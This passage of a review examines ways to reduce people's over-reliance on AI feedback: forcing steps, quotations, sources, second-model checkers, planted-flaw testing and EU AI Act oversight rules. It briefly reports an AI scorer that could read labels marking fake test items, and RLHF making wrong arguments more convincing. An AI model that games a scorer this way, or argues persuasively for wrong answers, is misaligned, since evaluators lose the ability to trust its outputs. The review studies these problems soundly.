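| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced the harm from wrong advice, but people still did much better on those questions with no AI at all. Overall accuracy barely changed, so forcing must also have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Working back from the averages, that accuracy was about 72% with an explanation and 67% with a forcing step. People also found the forcing designs more complex. The three designs did not differ significantly, so there is no reason from this trial to prefer judging first to a 30-second wait.

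A remedy like this pays off only if the AI is wrong often enough. If it raises accuracy by g points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by l points when the AI is right, it helps overall when

share of wrong advice > l / (g + l).

Here that is 5 / (19 + 5), or about 21%, just under the 25% in the trial. If the AI were wrong about 14% of the time, as GPT-5.2's criticisms were in the expert audit, the same forcing step would lower accuracy by one or two points. Forcing is easier to justify when the AI misses a lot, and an ingredient left off a list is more like a missed flaw than a false comment.

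Later tests are less encouraging. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had all 400 participants answer each question before they saw GPT-4o's advice. When wrong advice contradicted their answer to a logic question, 56% still switched to it. Three groups had a further safeguard, either a disclaimer, highlighting of the words the model was least sure of, or advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

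| Added safeguard | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 52% | 38% |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% |

Leaving the answer unstated reduced reliance on wrong advice but may also have reduced reliance on right advice. The drawbacks were clearer when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and people spent nearly twice as long on the advice relative to their first estimate.

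People who are more confident in their first answer seem less likely to adopt an AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports 206 cases in which one of 27 people first disagreed with an AI. Each extra point of confidence on a 5-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, after the researchers accounted for whether the AI was right. They ran this analysis after seeing the data, and the group was small.

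The type of forcing matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to judge an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group looked for hidden assumptions in the plan, one considered what would happen if a key step changed, one did both and one did neither. The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was significant only when compared with the "what if" group, not with the group that had no forcing step. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than no forcing. The group that did both rated its prompts the most helpful, but was not significantly more accurate than any other group.

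Forcing can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing may have worsened automation bias, and mentions physicians who grew tired of alerts. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who had to answer reflective questions still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

Another approach is to hide the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers helped people on the 46 questions the model got right but not on the 76 it got wrong. People who worked through smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern.

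An editor could judge first by writing down the main concerns about a manuscript before opening the AI review. Any concern missing from the review would then stand out, and few other remedies can reveal omissions. But a thorough list takes almost as long to write as a review, and a quick one may contain only problems the AI would also have found.

### Requiring quotations

Some systems must quote the passage that each criticism is about. Readers can then check the criticism more easily by searching for the quotation and reading the lines around it, and the search will fail if the AI invented the passage.

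The prompt in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* required the AI to give exact quotations as evidence. The experts rarely complained of misquotation, so most of the mistakes were in how the AI interpreted the passages it quoted. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, found that Claude Opus 5 gave exact quotations for 98.0% of its clinical claims but fully supported only 37.1% of them. The standard for full support was strict, since a quotation had to back every detail of the claim.

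The marking scheme in *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (2026) doesn't require evidence for comments such as "The paper lacks human evaluation", because there is no passage to quote when something is missing. This exemption covers one of the most common errors in the expert audit, which was reporting something as missing when it was in the paper. It might be better to require the AI to list the sections and terms it searched before making such a comment.

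Quotations help even less with a flaw that the AI never raised. Ten accurate quotations could increase an author's false confidence by convincing them that the AI had read everything closely.

Readers also have to use the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which participants could click to open two source passages for each claim. Of the participants, 64% opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. Explanations did not increase reliance on wrong answers in this study, and people often used the passages to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

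The format of the help affects how well people check AI answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked answers against a document faster when they had relevant passages or an AI's explanation, but the explanations made them worse at detecting wrong answers. For harder questions, the whole document may lead to more accurate judgments than selected passages. *HoT* (2025) tested highlighting the facts an answer relied on. The highlights cut checking time by about a quarter, to 47 seconds, but tended to make people believe the answer. With highlights, people correctly judged 84% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones.

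A checklist is better suited to preventing omissions, because it lists issues a reviewer might not have considered. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built one from criticisms in past conference reviews and used a language model to check each item against the paper. They estimate that a single human reviewer raises only about 6% of the distinct issues that a large pool of reviewers would raise. In a study with 20 people, the checklist cut the error in their ranking of papers from 0.48 to 0.22, relative to the NeurIPS 2021 order. This shows that they agreed more closely with earlier reviewers, but not that they found more real flaws. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a shared checklist can also bias everyone in the same direction, for instance by drawing attention away from issues it leaves out.

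### Sources, contradictions and stated uncertainty

Readers might trust weak feedback less if it came with visible reasons for doubt. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions with an AI's help. The researchers varied whether the AI's answer was right, whether the AI explained it and whether it linked to sources.

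| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. When there was no explanation, sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, and few other remedies have done both. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the high agreement with wrong answers is weak evidence about everyday use.

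Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so clicking may not explain the whole difference. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, which users of other tools can't assume.

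When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources reduced people's agreement with it by ten points but raised their confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Measuring confidence alone would have suggested that sources made the problem worse. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) measured stated trust, which rose when answers had citations, even random ones, and fell when people checked them. Citations can therefore make an answer seem more trustworthy without improving its substance, but the study doesn't show whether they led anyone to a worse decision.

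In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanations contradicted themselves, as 3 of the 12 did. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally and involved only three questions, so other features of those questions could have contributed to the difference. Better models may also give fewer of these warning signs, since RLHF made wrong arguments more consistent in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

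Stating uncertainty has had mixed results. *Engaging with AI* reports that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. In Bo and colleagues' trial, highlighting uncertain words made people rely on the AI less and rate its advice lower, but did not significantly improve their choice of when to follow it. The highlights marked words to which the model had assigned low probability, which is different from uncertainty about whether an argument is right.

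A confidence level on each feedback comment could help an author decide which comments to check first, but it covers only the flaws the tool commented on. To judge how much the tool may have missed, the author would need information about the whole review, such as the share of similar flaws the tool usually finds.

### A second model as checker

A second model can check the first model's comments and remove false criticisms, but to find flaws the first model missed, it has to review the work independently. Both methods work best when the models make different mistakes.

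Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes when they choose the better of two answers. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges with unrelated errors. Their ten main judges had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right over 90% of the time on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, only about one point better than the average model alone.

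Using a rival company's model does not reliably solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer make more similar errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's models did with one another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a specialised decision model also shared errors with language models. These findings fit the overlap between AI reviewers in the expert audit.

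Independent reviews still help, as the pooled results of Litvak's test showed. But all nine model versions on the leaderboard missed the same 9 in 100 errors, because some errors were hard for all of them. If their misses had been independent, all nine would have missed only about one in 2,000. The extra reviews cost well under a dollar each, so the main burden is the time it takes to read and check their comments.

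In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to insert false statements into human reviews. Four specialised fact-checkers did little better than chance at identifying the altered reviews. A general-purpose model that received relevant passages and worked examples did much better on single sentences, with 82% accuracy. A checker like this could spare an author some false criticisms, but the author might then trust the review more even if it misses just as many weaknesses.

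### Planting flaws to test a tool

A journal, company or laboratory can plant known flaws in its own kind of work and count how many a tool finds. This replaces a guess about the tool's sensitivity with a measurement. For a measured sensitivity s and n planted flaws, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n).

The table uses the earlier example of a tool that finds 40% of flaws. It shows how precisely a test would measure that sensitivity if the measured value were exactly 40%, and what this implies for a manuscript with a clean report.

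| Planted flaws | Plausible sensitivity | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10–70% | 14–33% |
| 25 | 21–59% | 18–30% |
| 50 | 26–54% | 20–28% |
| 100 | 30–50% | 21–27% |
| 400 | 35–45% | 23–26% |

Testing a tool on about 50 to 100 planted flaws gives a usable estimate of the share it finds, but ten are enough to expose a badly mistaken belief about that share. A tool that finds 90% of flaws would find six or fewer out of ten only about 1% of the time, while one that finds 40% would do so about 95% of the time. Even a tool that finds all 30 planted flaws could still miss up to about 10% of similar ones.

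These figures assume that each flaw is a separate test. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, the three runs on each program always agreed, so the researchers treated the 72 runs as 24 cases. This gave a plausible range of 80% to 99% for the model's sensitivity. Testing several flaws in one paper can cause a similar problem. If their results have a correlation of 0.1, Hossain's formula implies that 100 flaws in ten papers provide about as much information as 53 in separate papers. The main planted-defect result in *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, no longer held after a correction of this kind. The study also tested its AI scorer on fake claims with labels that contained the word "SEED", and the scorer could read those labels.

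Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, and tests that use them need repeating when the tool changes. Litvak notes that providers update some models without changing their names, and that the two commercial reviewing tools did not disclose their versions. None of these studies tested whether people look harder for missed flaws after learning what share of flaws a tool caught in testing.

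### Warnings and training

The disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' trial told people to verify the information because the AI might not know the full context. On the logic questions, it was the only safeguard that significantly improved people's decisions about when to follow the AI, and it added little time. However, there were only two logic questions, and the disclaimer brought no significant overall improvement on the bean estimates. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears every time.

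The evidence for training is thinner. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from language models after training in AI. But the AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial still scored much lower when the advice contained errors. People also don't always follow rules they know, as when ICML reviewers used banned AI help.

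### Article 14 and the limits of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes some that evaluate students' learning but does not mention scientific peer review, so most AI feedback on manuscripts falls outside the article.

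The article does not apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, recently adopted amendments postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. A notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

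Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that these policies depend on people for protection they cannot reliably provide. The policies then create a false sense of security, because agencies can adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the human in charge and avoid responsibility for the harm. A journal could avoid responsibility in a similar way by publishing a paper after an AI review and noting that an editor made the final decision. Even if the journal had told the editor about automation bias, that would not show that the editor could resist it.

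A defender of Article 14 could reply that it requires more than awareness, and that a system's design affects how well people oversee it. The trials partly support this, since forcing steps and source links both reduced reliance on wrong answers. But in the meal experiment, people with a forcing step still did much worse than people without AI on the questions the AI got wrong. Before treating reviewers' approval as a safeguard, an organisation could test them on work with planted flaws, with and without the AI.
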